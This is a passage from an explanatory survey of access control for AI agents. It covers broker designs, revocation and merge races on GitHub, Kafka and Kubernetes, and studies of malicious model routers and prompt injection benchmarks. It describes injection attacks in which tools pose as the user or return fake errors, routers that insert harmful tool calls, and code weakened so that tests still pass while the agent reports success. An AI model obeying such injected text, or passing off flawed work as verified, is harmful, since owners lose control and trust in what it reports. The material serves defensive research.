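Without them, AID-Guard leaves the action unresolved and does not retry it. Tong and colleagues tested these conditions on the payment service Stripe, in test mode, and the email service Resend. All 210 trials of ordinary operation on Stripe matched their predictions. In 30 races between confirming a payment and cancelling it, no payment went through twice, but the cancellation won every time, so the trials did not cover the case where the confirmation wins. On Resend, the protection against duplicates lasts only 24 hours, which is how long the service keeps a record of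 a request.

The researchers also tested AID-Guard in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. When they submitted 44 attacks directly, as a fully compromised agent would, AID-Guard blocked all of them and allowed all 44 matching legitimate actions. When real models ran the agent without protection, the attacks caused harm in only 1 of 144 runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7 of 144 with Qwen3 Max. AID-Guard reduced both to zero, but it also cut the number of harmless tasks the agents finished from 41 to 20 of 48 with DeepSeek and from 42 to 25 with Qwen. When the researchers used a simple method that marks untrusted text in the prompt with DeepSeek instead, there were also no harmful runs, and the agent still finished 41 tasks.

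Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent used an approved tool with arguments that did not exactly match the list of approved actions. In a later run with looser permissions that allowed three uses, DeepSeek finished 22 tasks instead of 12 and Qwen finished 26 instead of 17, still without a harmful effect. The experiment took the list from the benchmark's own answers, but in everyday use someone would have to write it. The experiment therefore tested how well AID-Guard enforces a correct list, but not how easily a user could produce one.

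### The Sovereign Execution Broker: rules the cloud cannot express

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar idea to cloud infrastructure. An agent proposes a change, and a separate system reviews it and signs a certificate for that change alone. The broker is the only program on the agent's path that can obtain a credential to make changes. It checks that the certificate is genuine, current, unrevoked and unused, and matches the request. It also checks that the company's policy has not changed since the review and that the affected resource is still in nearly the same state. Then it requests a temporary credential and carries out the change.

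The guarantee is that an untrusted agent cannot change a production system unless its request passes all these checks. The proof assumes that no agent holds another credential that could make the change, and that the cloud refuses changes from everyone except the broker and staff with emergency access, who must keep their credentials away from agents. These assumptions amount to complete mediation, which the cloud provider partly enforces. The broker does not check whether a change is wise, so if the reviewing system approves a harmful one, the broker carries it out.

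In He and Yu's main example, an agent has a certificate that allows it to open port 443 in a firewall to one range of internal addresses. AWS's permission system can limit the temporary credential to adding incoming rules to one firewall group, but it may be unable to limit those rules' port or address range. The broker therefore sends the request through its own proxy, which reads the body and compares both values with the certificate. If neither the cloud nor a proxy can enforce some part of the certificate, the broker refuses to act.

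So the limit on the port is a local control, while AWS enforces the limits on the operation and the firewall group. If someone stole the temporary credential and could reach AWS without going through the proxy, they could open a different port in the same group. AWS issues such credentials for at least 900 seconds. He and Yu rely on further AWS conditions, such as the network a request comes from, to block requests that bypass the proxy.

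The broker's check of the resource's state can also miss a recent update. The broker reads the state from AWS, compares it with what the reviewer saw, and then sends the change. Someone else can alter the firewall after the broker reads the state but before it sends the change, and AWS may return out-of-date information. AID-Guard avoids this problem where a provider accepts preconditions. The Sovereign Execution Broker can check any service that lets it read the current state, but this gives weaker protection.

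In tests, the broker rejected all 1,000 requests in each of nine kinds of attack or failure, such as reused certificates and altered ports. This confirms that it applies its rules, but the test setup gave the agent no way to bypass it. A revoked certificate could still work for up to 5.2 seconds because the broker checked for revocations every five seconds. The broker added about 137 milliseconds to a typical AWS change, mostly for reading the current state and obtaining the credential.

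Some of the details He and Yu report may be unreliable. They give the time to obtain an AWS credential as 105.2 milliseconds in one place and 46.7 milliseconds in their tables. They also report using 60-second tokens on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, but the version they used rejects requests for tokens that last less than ten minutes.

The broker would not have addressed a theft like the Drift one, because it controls changes but lets agents read freely. The Drift attacker copied data and changed almost nothing.

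### Standards for agents in late 2026

In late 2026, an organisation can delegate authority to agents using finished standards, but these were written for applications in general. The IETF completed token exchange, detailed authorisation requests and DPoP between 2020 and 2023. All three are optional additions to OAuth, so a customer can use them only if the provider supports them.

MCP, the common standard for agents' tools, also uses OAuth for remote servers. Since June 2025, its specification has required a server to accept only tokens issued for that server, and has forbidden it to pass a client's token to another service. These rules address a form of the confused deputy problem, in which a server that forwards tokens can be tricked into using one on a service the token's owner never intended. But the server still needs a credential for the service behind it, and MCP does not determine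 how much access that credential gives.

Work on passing permission through longer chains of services began before agents became common. By 2025, the IETF's OAuth group was drafting a method for carrying a user's identity from one organisation's systems to another's. It was also drafting a short-lived token that records who started a task as the task moves between services within one organisation. Okta and other members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, were working on a profile called IPSIE, which includes a common way for services to warn each other about a compromised account and revoke tokens everywhere at once. After the Drift theft, by contrast, Salesloft, Salesforce, Google and individual customers revoked credentials separately over more than two weeks.

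Most of the designs made for agents are proposals and prototypes. Hartman's credential broker, for example, has no IETF endorsement. Tong and colleagues list several other 2026 systems, all described in preprints, that check authority when an action takes effect. They treat OAuth, DPoP and macaroons as foundations.

Providers still rely on cutting off a whole application after something goes wrong. According to its *Security Advisory* (2026), Salesforce disabled Klue Battlecards, another outside app, for every customer in June 2026 after detecting unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data. Salesforce did not say how anyone had gained access. As with Drift, it traced the problem to the app's connection rather than a fault in its own platform.

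## Approved work that changes or continues: GitHub merges and Kafka revocation

After a provider revokes a token, as Salesforce and Salesloft did with Drift's tokens in August 2025, it refuses any new request that carries the token. But a request it has already accepted may not need the token again, and can take effect after the revocation. A related problem is that a permission can stay valid while its target changes. For example, an owner approves one version of some code, and a different version is in its place by the time the provider acts. In both cases, the provider may be working as documented, and the local control may have checked everything it could.

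EffectBound, a research tool from September 2026, analyses both problems. Its author tested it on the code host GitHub, on Kubernetes, and on NATS and Kafka, which pass messages between programs. The tool is built around effect closure, which means that nothing already authorised can still lead to an effect the owner's rules forbid.

### A merge tool with no field for the commit

Developers on GitHub use pull requests to propose merging one branch, a separate line of work on the code, into another. Each saved version on a branch is a commit, which GitHub identifies by a code called a SHA, and the latest commit is the branch's head. Suppose a manager reviews and approves pull request 42 when its head is commit h1, then tells an agent to merge it. Before the agent does so, someone pushes another commit to the branch, and the head becomes h2, which the manager has never seen.

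In the version of GitHub's official MCP server that EffectBound tested, the merge tool has no field for the commit that the owner approved. In the test, the server read commit h1, the branch moved to h2, and the tool merged h2. The same server correctly merged a pull request that had not changed.

GitHub's own API does have such a field. A program that calls the API directly can add the SHA of h1 to its merge request, and GitHub then merges only if the head still matches. This precondition leaves no gap for a push between the comparison and the merge. EffectBound reports a test with 25 pairs of direct API calls. Without the SHA, GitHub merged the wrong commit in all 25 cases where the branch had moved. With it, GitHub rejected all 25 of those merges and completed all 25 in which the branch had not moved.

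A local control in front of the MCP tool would receive the same request to merge pull request 42 whether the head was h1 or h2. It could refuse the request but could not limit the merge to h1. The point of no return is the merge itself, which happens on GitHub's machines. This limitation matters most when the person who opened the pull request also controls its branch, as outside contributors usually do. That person could get a harmless commit approved and push a harmful one just before the merge.

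An owner can work around the omission by writing a merge tool that calls GitHub's API and fills in the SHA from the approval record. This is safer than letting the model fill in that field, because it might read the latest commit and copy in h2. Complete mediation also requires blocking the agent's access to the official tool.

GitHub now also documents an asynchronous merge, which runs in the background. If the request has no SHA, GitHub records the branch's head commit when the request arrives and cancels the merge if anyone pushes before it runs. The recorded commit may not be the one the manager reviewed. If someone pushes h2 after the review but before the request, GitHub takes h2 as the expected commit and merges it.

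If an agent requests an asynchronous merge while another merge of the same pull request is waiting, GitHub returns the earlier request's identifier and warns that its options may differ. An agent that asked to merge h1 could therefore end up tracking another program's request to merge h2. It can detect the mismatch by checking the expected commit in the status report for the waiting merge.

EffectBound tested a version of the MCP server retrieved in August 2026. The missing field was reported privately to GitHub, and that discussion was still open when the results were submitted.

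### Why no local rule can fix it

Even a more careful agent could not solve this problem with the current tool, as two situations show. In situation A, nobody changes the branch after the agent last checks it, and the owner wants the merge to go through. In situation U, someone pushes h2 just after that check, and the owner does not want the merge. When the agent has to choose among the tool's three options, it has received the same responses in both situations.

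| Option | Situation A: the branch stays at h1 | Situation U: h2 arrives after the last read |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Correct | Merges code that nobody approved |
| Read the branch again | Returns h1, and the agent faces the same choice | The push can always come after the newest read |
| Abort | Leaves approved work undone | Correct |

The branch can still change between the agent's final read and the merge, however many times the agent rereads it.

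The argument applies to any remote service. Write o for everything the local side has observed and M for its rule for choosing what to do. Then

o(A) = o(U) ⇒ M(o(A)) = M(o(U))

If two remote situations look identical locally but require different choices, any local rule makes the wrong choice in at least one of them. Using a better model or waiting longer doesn't help, because the event that determines the right choice may not have happened yet. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since a guarantee requires every choice the rule might make to be safe.

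The precondition removes the dilemma because the same request is right in both situations, so the agent doesn't need to know which one it is in. The agent sends "merge if the head is h1", and GitHub merges in situation A and returns an error in situation U.

The argument concerns guarantees, not probabilities. If an agent merges half a second after its last read, a push will rarely land in between, and a small team might reasonably accept that risk. But an attacker who controls the branch can choose when to push, so the rarity of accidental collisions offers little protection against a deliberate one.

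EffectBound turns the argument into a calculation. An analyst describes the provider as a finite set of states, together with the actions available to the local side and everything the provider might do in response. Let G be the states in which the work is finished and no rule has been broken, and let Pre(X) be the safe states from which some action leads into X whatever the provider does. The tool then computes

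Win₀ = G, Winₙ₊₁ = G ∪ Pre(Winₙ)

until the set stops growing. If the starting state is in the final set, the local side has a strategy that always works. If it isn't, no strategy exists within the model, and the tool produces a certificate that shows, for every available action, how the provider's response can leave the local side stuck or in breach of a rule. Adding the precondition to the GitHub model brings the starting state into the winning set.

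Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirmed all 17 published certificates, 15 of which show that no strategy exists. But Lean checks only what follows from the model, not whether the analyst described GitHub correctly or left out a route by which the provider can produce the effect. To reduce this risk, EffectBound requires at least two kinds of evidence for each assumption about the provider, drawn from documentation, source code and controlled tests. One person wrote all the models and the tests used to challenge them.

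### From a grant to an effect

The merge went wrong because the target moved. To cover revocation as well, EffectBound follows each permission through a chain of five links.

| Link | Meaning | In the GitHub case | In the Kafka case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The permission behind individual decisions | Permission to merge the reviewed commit | A rule that lets a program write messages |
| Authorisation | One decision to allow something | Approval of pull request 42 at h1 | The server's check of one write request |
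| Carrier | Whatever takes that decision towards an effect | The merge request | The write request in progress |
| Point of no return | The last moment at which anyone can prevent the effect | GitHub's combined check and merge | The moment before the server stores the message |
| Effect | The change itself | Merged code | A stored message |

A carrier can last much longer than a web request. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued tasks, timers, webhooks, reservations, retry records and credentials derived from other credentials. An agent can create any of these in a few seconds, and they can remain active on a provider's machines after the agent's own program has stopped.

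EffectBound calls a carrier open if it can still pass the point of no return, with no further chance for the local side to intervene, and cause an effect that the authorisation doesn't cover or the owner's rules reject. For an authorisation a, and with q standing for what the local side knows,

EffectClosed(a, q) ⇔ no carrier of a is open in any history consistent with q.

The condition covers every history consistent with q because the local side cannot determine which one occurred. For example, an empty queue on a status page does not close an authorisation if a worker could already have taken the last job.

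This definition separates three claims that people easily confuse when they say that access has ended:

- **No new use.** The provider will refuse any further request under the grant.
- **No path to a forbidden effect.** Nothing already authorised can still cause a change that the owner's rules reject. This is effect closure.
- **No work still running.** Nothing already authorised can still cause any effect at all, forbidden or permitted.

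The last claim implies effect closure, but effect closure doesn't imply that work has stopped. A merge request that names h1 may still be on its way to GitHub, but it is harmless because it can merge only h1. Blocking new use and closing existing paths are independent. A provider can refuse all new requests while an old one is still in progress, or keep accepting new requests when none are in progress.

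An owner who withdraws a permission usually wants both. For a grant g, EffectBound therefore defines full closure as

Closed(g) ⇔ no new use of g, and EffectClosed(a) for every authorisation a issued under g.

### A write that arrives after the revocation

Kafka stores messages in logs on a group of servers called brokers. Access rules determine which programs may write to which topic, a named stream of messages. According to *KIP-801*, an Apache Kafka design document, the rules are kept in a shared log that every broker reads continuously. One broker can therefore be slightly behind another in reading rule changes.

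An administrator can delete the rule that lets an agent write to an Apache Kafka topic. Kafka's programming documentation, on the page *Class DeleteAclsResult*, describes a result that succeeds only if all the requested deletions succeed. The description does not mention requests in progress. EffectBound compared this success signal with two stricter ones on a test system with three brokers running Kafka 4.3.1.

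| The administrator waits until | What this establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka reports that the deletion succeeded | Kafka has recorded the deletion | A broker that is behind can accept a new write |
| Every broker has applied the deletion | No new write can pass the permission check | A write that passed the check earlier can still reach the log |
| Every broker has applied it and all earlier writes have finished | The revoked rule can cause no further writes | Nothing, within the limits of the test |

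With Kafka's own signal, the forbidden message reached the log in all 10 trials. Waiting for every broker to apply the revocation is not enough either, though an earlier version of the model assumed it was. A broker checks permission when a write request arrives and stores the message in a later step, without checking again. In a test, the broker still stored a message whose request had been paused between those two steps and released only after every broker had applied the revocation.

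In the repair, called Effect Fence, each write request records which version of the access rules admitted it. The request also holds a lease, which marks it as active until the broker has stored the message. A revocation closes the old version so that no new request can obtain a lease under it, then waits for the existing leases to end. The administrator receives confirmation only after those leases have ended and every broker has shown that it applied the deletion since it last started.

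With Effect Fence, no forbidden message reached the log in 10 trials, and all 10 permitted tasks finished. The author also tested variants with parts of the design removed, running each eight times. When the system blocked new requests without waiting for earlier ones to finish, the old write could still reach the log. The same was true when it waited once while still accepting new requests. Delaying all work on the broker prevented this, but it also held up programs whose permission nobody had revoked. The complete version delayed only the requests under the revoked rule.

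The repair reduced Kafka's median throughput by 18.9% with 32 programs writing at once and by 15.0% with 128, though individual runs varied widely. A stuck request also delays the confirmation for as long as it stays stuck, as it did in all 120 trials that tested this. That seems the right behaviour, since an early confirmation would be false. The broker still blocks new use straight away, so an administrator dealing with a break-in does not have to wait for the confirmation.

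The result covers only one program making simple writes to one topic on a fixed group of brokers. The author did not test Kafka's transactions, network failures between brokers or most changes to the group. The prototype hooks into the broker's internal code, so a company that runs its own Kafka could install something similar, but a customer of a hosted Kafka service would need the provider to do it.

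That customer can do part of the job locally. If all the agent's writes go through a proxy, the proxy can stop sending, wait until Kafka has answered every request, and then report that none of the agent's writes are outstanding. This fails if a request times out, leaving its outcome unknown, or if another program has been writing under the same permission without going through the proxy.

### Three repairs on six paths

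Naming the commit fixed the GitHub merge, but it would not have helped with Kafka, where the message was already the intended one. EffectBound found that each of six paths from authorisation to effect needed one of three repairs: bind the request to the approved target, check the authority again after the last relevant change, or wait for work in progress to finish.

| Path | What happens without the repair | Forbidden effects before | Repair | Forbidden effects after | Permitted work completed |
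|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | The branch moves after approval | 25 of 25 | Bind to the commit | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| NATS redelivery | NATS delivers one job twice | 10 of 10 | Bind to a job identifier | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Kubernetes object | Software alters the object after the first check | 25 of 25 | Recheck the final object | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Kubernetes permission | An administrator removes the permission while a request waits | 30 of 30 | Recheck the permission | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
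| NATS purge | A job has already left the queue when someone empties it | 30 of 30 | Wait for the job to finish | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kafka write | An old request outlasts the revocation | 10 of 10 | Wait for old requests | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The author arranged each test to produce the failure, so the "before" figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. Most tests held the work after its authorisation, changed something, waited for the provider's sign of success, and then released the work. A result of 30 of 30 means that the path exists and that the test reached it reliably. The author also chose the six paths because they differ from one another, so the results cannot show how many services have the same weakness.

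*Binding* suits cases in which the provider looks up the target late or might carry out the same job twice. In the NATS redelivery test, an application had authorised one job to publish one message, but two deliveries of the job produced two messages. Giving both attempts the same identifier let NATS discard the second message, but NATS keeps identifiers only for a set time. When that time was half a second, a retry after 0.8 seconds produced a duplicate.

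In Kubernetes, several pieces of software may modify a request to create an object before the system stores it. One of them can add special privileges after an earlier check has approved the object. A rule that inspects the final version caught all 25 such changes. This recheck works because nothing modifies the object after the last inspection.

The other Kubernetes test more closely resembles the Kafka case. A program sent a request to create a configuration object. After the request passed the permission check, the author paused it and deleted the only rule that granted the permission. Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind, but stored the object from the paused request as soon as the author released it. A second permission check after the pause prevented this in all 30 trials. Checking and storing are still separate steps, so Kubernetes could store the object if someone deleted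 the rule between them. The second check makes that gap much smaller, whereas GitHub's precondition removes it.

*Waiting* is for work that will not go through another check. In the NATS purge test, the author emptied a queue after NATS had handed one job to an application. NATS then showed no stored messages and no pending deliveries, but the application still finished the job and published its message in all 30 trials. The counters were correct because they describe only NATS, not the application, and NATS's maintainers told the author that this separation is intentional. The application's owner can ensure that no job outlasts the purge by tracking each job and treating the purge as complete only when the last one ends.

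So this repair is local, unlike most of the others. The company that runs a Kubernetes cluster can add the two rechecks, and so can the customer of a hosted cluster if the host allows it. For GitHub and NATS redelivery, the provider already offers the means of binding, and the owner only has to use it. Kafka needed new code inside the broker.

### Controls that disappear between the API and the tool

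To test whether GitHub's merge tool was an isolated oversight, EffectBound examined 20 operations on remote services. It followed one protective control in each, such as the commit field, through three layers: the provider's API, the software library that programmers use to call it, and the tool that an agent uses. The author had registered the plan in advance.

The libraries kept the control in all 20 operations, but the agent tools kept it in 11. Two tools left it out, two weakened it, and five moved it to a different point in the decision, where it may no longer protect the effect.

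Twenty operations are too few to give a rate for agent tools in general, but in this sample the libraries preserved everything, and the loss occurred only in the layer built for agents. A plausible reason is that a tool with fewer fields is easier for a model to use correctly, and an optional field like GitHub's looks like an obvious one to drop. A better design would hide the field from the model but let the owner's software fill it in.

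If an agent reaches a service through MCP, the owner therefore cannot judge the service's safety from the provider's API documentation alone. A policy proxy placed before the MCP tool can strictly limit who may merge what, but it cannot specify the approved commit because the tool has no field for it.

### When a revocation is complete

The Kafka tests assumed that the revocation reached every broker. In a larger system, part of the owner's own equipment may fail to receive it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied a company that controls its agents through several gateways, each of which remembers what an agent may do. They divide a revocation into six stages:

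| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sender has put the notice in a queue |
| C2 | A receiver has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiver has stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period afterwards |

Liu and colleagues built this arrangement on 16 machines, with two receivers that each passed notices to four gateways. They then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, so it looked complete to the sender, but the four gateways never received it. Of 225 calls in total, 112 reached those gateways, and all 112 were let through and wrote real files and database entries. With the connection intact, no calls took effect.

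The share of 112 in 225 reflects how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, and it was the same in all 30 rounds and in a complete repeat on new machines. The result shows that the failure can go unnoticed when delivery succeeds, but not how often this happens.

The proof has the same structure as the GitHub argument. Two runs can be identical through C3 and then differ. In one, every gateway refuses the agent, while in the other, one gateway never receives the revocation and lets a call through. Anyone who looks only at stages C0 to C3 must give the same verdict on both runs, and so cannot reliably declare the revocation complete.

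The researchers also let an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model, continue freely on ten file and database tasks after a revocation. When the gateways had received the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When they had not, the agent had no signal to stop. It made 344 more calls, and 145 of them changed something.

Reaching C4 isn't enough in general to show that a revocation is complete, although in these experiments it coincided with no further effects. In the Kafka case, an old write still arrived after every broker had begun to refuse new ones. A gateway can also confirm late, after it has let calls through. In eight test cases, stopping at C3 led to seven false declarations that the revocation was complete, and stopping at C4 led to five. The researchers' monitor, which waits for C5, made none. Its verdict covers only the gateways, calls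 and period listed beforehand, so it misses any gateway left off the list.

The problem becomes harder when an agent uses several providers. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that places a message in one provider's queue and makes a reservation with another. The owner then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase or some other lasting change. Task cancellation in MCP is cooperative, meaning the remote side accepts the request to try to stop but doesn't guarantee that everything has stopped.

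Asking each provider whether it has finished doesn't show that all work has stopped either. One provider may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and the next may report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are true, but work is still under way. Zhu and Wang therefore require the providers to account for every message that passes between them and to install a barrier where each effect occurs.

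The design also avoids stopping too much work. A remote worker may serve two departments when only one withdraws its permission. Shutting the worker down would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it alone might let it finish the revoked work under the other department's authority. The worker may continue only after the system explicitly moves its remaining work to the permission that is still valid, and only if that permission is sufficient by itself.

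In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task or retiring the permission at its source did not stop an effect that was already scheduled. Adding the barrier stopped it, even after a restart. The runs used no real provider, so they test the protocol's logic but do not show whether providers would support it.

The protocol gives one of three answers: the permission can have no further effect, it still can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never justifies the first answer. Nor can the protocol ever give that answer for a provider that offers no way to query work in progress, block it, make it expire or obtain a final receipt. Insufficient evidence may be common. EffectBound examined eight operations to see whether the available evidence could support an analysis, and seven lacked some necessary fact, such as what the provider's success message meant or which authorisation running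 work belonged to.

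## What comes back: altered, hostile and false responses

An owner learns what a remote service did mainly from the service's response, and the agent chooses its next action from the same response. A bad response can therefore lead an agent to do harm even if every request it has sent so far was properly authorised. Responses can go wrong in three ways:

| Threat | Where the fault lies | Example |
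|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | In the returned content | A web page tells the agent to send a file elsewhere |
| Alteration on the way | With someone between the service and the agent | A middleman replaces one command in a model's answer |
| False report | In the service's account of its own actions | A service answers "deleted" but keeps the data |

A digital signature from the service can reveal that a response was altered. It doesn't protect against hostile or false responses, because the service can also sign a page with hidden instructions or a false report.

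### A middleman that can read and change everything

Many agents reach their AI model through a third-party API router, also called a relay. The agent sends its request to the router, which forwards it to a model provider (the company that runs the model) and returns the answer. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use routers to get lower prices, easier payment or models unavailable in their region. Most agent software allows users to connect through a router. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular agents and chat programs for which a custom model address would make sense, and found that 23 accepted one or let users supply their own credentials.

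Encryption does not protect the content from the router because the agent has one encrypted connection to the router, and the router has another to the model provider. The router must decrypt each message in between to read which model the user wants, attach the right credential and count the usage. The agent can verify that it is connected to the router, and the router can verify that it is connected to the provider, but the agent cannot verify that the answer came from the provider.

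A model's answer contains text for people to read and structured tool calls for the agent program to run. If a tool call has the right format, the program treats it as coming from the model. A router can change only one argument in a call. It can also ask the same model to rewrite the explanation to fit the changed call.

An owner could sometimes discover that a router is altering answers. In data from Luo and colleagues, a statistical test that compares two sets of answers flagged 54% of the runs with rewritten explanations, with its false-alarm rate set at 5%. Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody can detect such changes afterwards. Because the test compares many answers at once, an agent cannot use it to decide whether to run the next command.

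### What routers did in tests

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid routers from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen used or tried Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency.

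Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that two routers evaded short tests, one by altering responses only after 50 requests and the other by altering them only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user.

An honest router can also expose its customers, because a request may pass through several routers and the customer usually chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak relays, and other people's traffic soon began to flow through them, including 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without human approval. Running the router software oneself removes the outside operator, but not every risk. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, that stole credentials.

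Wu and colleagues got a more reassuring result in October 2026, when they tested 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 answers to routine requests for code and installation instructions and found no confirmed malicious insertions.

The two studies sampled different markets, so their results don't contradict each other. Wu and colleagues included only relays with English-language sites that took cards or PayPal, while Liu and colleagues bought some of theirs on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu. The later study also used standalone requests that contained no secrets and never led to a command being run, so it could have missed a router that acts maliciously only in unattended sessions. Neither sample was random, so neither shows what share of all routers are malicious.

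Wu and colleagues did find other problems. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls although the request had switched tools off. All the calls were to a harmless dummy tool, and 24 came from one relay. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test. In the first round, the researchers also flagged nine of the 20 relays because their answers to test questions differed too much from the official model's. A relay might have substituted a cheaper model, but changed instructions could also explain the difference.

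A relay that passes this test may still be substituting models. When the researchers simulated a relay that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the related model GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged only 4% of the simulations.

### What one changed tool call can do

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, studied what happens after a router alters an answer. They placed their own router between four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and the models. The router replayed recorded answers and inserted one harmful tool call at a random point in each run. They wrote 400 such calls and tried each on three programming tasks, for 1,200 runs per setting. Some insertions replaced the model's whole answer, while others came with a newly written explanation that made the call look routine.

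No agent blocked an inserted call in any setting, partly because the researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions. Even in planning mode, where the agent is only supposed to read files, Claude Code ran a call that the router had inserted, because the restriction is an instruction to the model and the program does not enforce it. Other modes ask a model to review risky actions, but the review request went through the same router.

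The user might not notice anything wrong. In the runs that measured the effect, the insertion lowered the agents' task success rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

Luo and colleagues tested a subtler attack, in which the router adds a security flaw to otherwise correct code. They call the result "False-Green Verification", because the ordinary tests pass and the agent reports success. In one demonstration, Claude Code was fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The model's code made untrusted text safe before displaying it. The router replaced one function with another that skipped this step, and all the ordinary tests still passed.

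Across 60 Django runs chosen because such a change was possible, the code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of runs with the attack and 10.5% without it. The attacked code passed the ordinary tests in 51.7% of runs, compared with about 60% for unaltered code. On a set of simpler programming problems, 99.7% of the attacked solutions that passed the ordinary tests had the weakness. These results show that ordinary tests reveal little about security, but the results don't measure how often real routers make such changes.

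### Instructions hidden in returned data

An attacker can influence an agent through a response by running a tool the agent uses, or by putting text where a legitimate tool will find it. Neither method requires a position between the agent and its model. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both on ten models with working MCP tools. Its 2,000 attack cases are built from 65 ordinary user tasks and six harmful goals, such as altering a stored file. An attack counted as successful if the harmful change took place.

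In one attack, a hostile tool's response is disguised as a new message from the user. In another, the response is a fake error message that tells the agent to do something else before the tool will work. In the third, the tool is legitimate, but the document it retrieves contains instructions.

| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool pretends to be the user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
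| Tool returns a fake error | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 85.3% |
| Honest tool retrieves a hostile document | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. One reason is that an attack succeeds only if the model can carry out the harmful task, so an attack on a weak model may fail because the model can't do the task. But the two attacks by hostile tools almost never succeeded against GPT-5, although it completed most of its ordinary tasks. The attack using hostile documents succeeded much more often. The figures for that attack are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that they come from few trials.

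All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are also vulnerable. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues reported tests on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which attacks hidden in tool results succeeded in 45.0% of cases against GPT-5.4, 46.2% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.1% against GLM-5.1. By contrast, attacks on unprotected agents rarely caused harm in the AgentDojo tests of AID-Guard. Success rates depend heavily on the attack and the benchmark, so a low rate on one test is weak evidence that a model is safe with hostile responses in general.

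### What local controls still achieve

*Checking the final tool call* works wherever the call came from. A policy proxy between the agent and Jira can refuse a forbidden deletion whether the model made a mistake, followed a hidden instruction or never proposed the deletion. An agent program that has switched tools off can simply reject every tool call it receives, which would have caught all 30 unwanted calls in the study by Wu and colleagues.

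The check is much weaker when the agent's job requires broad permissions. Fu and colleagues tried an allowlist of web domains and software packages. It stopped 31% to 44% of the inserted calls, depending on how the router had inserted them. The allowlist could not detect a bug in new code, for example, because the code might not contact an outside domain or install a package.

They also had a second model review calls, this time over a direct connection that bypassed the router. The review blocked between 39% and 64% of the harmful calls, depending on the reviewing model and the type of insertion. Between 9% and 53% of the calls it blocked were harmless. Edits to existing files never triggered a review, so this check would have missed a change like the one in the Django demonstration.

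A person can catch some of what these checks miss. In one run, the agent was fixing a false warning in a code-checking tool when the inserted call downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. A developer who read that command would probably have seen that it was unrelated to the task, but one wrong function in a long, otherwise correct edit is much harder to spot.

Preventing returned data from determining which actions an agent takes is a stronger defence against hidden instructions. In CaMeL, a design from 2025, one model plans the work using only the user's request. A second model reads the returned data but cannot call tools, so instructions in a document cannot add a step to the plan.

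CaMeL relies on the plan coming from the first model, but a router can change the plan on its way to the agent. Luo and colleagues attacked CaMeL this way on AgentDojo. The attack's success rate was 14.5% at first, but rose to 50.1% when they put the harmful action into the plan itself. CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 87.2% to 37.9%.

*Filtering the content* catches crude attacks. Liu and colleagues' screening for unusual responses flagged 89.0% of plain insertions but only about half of the evasive ones, according to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about their study. A trained detector tested by Zhang and colleagues reduced the average success rate of all their attacks from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also reduced the share of user tasks completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. A proxy like Redpanda's can reliably remove a named field from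 a response, but it has no equally reliable rule for recognising a harmful sentence or a wrong number.

None of these checks protects secrets that the agent sends to the router, because the router has already read them by the time a response arrives. The owner has to keep secrets out of the requests, for instance with a credential broker.

### When "deleted" does not mean deleted

Suppose an agent asks two storage services to delete a file. One erases every copy, while the other hides the file from the customer and keeps it. Both reply "deleted", then "not found" when the agent asks for the file again. As with the GitHub merge, the owner's side receives the same messages in both cases, so no local rule can tell the services apart.

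Even an honest service can mislead users about whether data is gone. PocketOS's data survived in a disaster backup, but an owner who wanted it gone for legal reasons would have wrongly believed it was erased. Railway's API also reports success during the 48-hour delay, while the volume still exists. "Deleted" can mean that the service has accepted the request, hidden the data, erased the main copy or erased every copy, and only the provider's documentation can establish which meaning applies.

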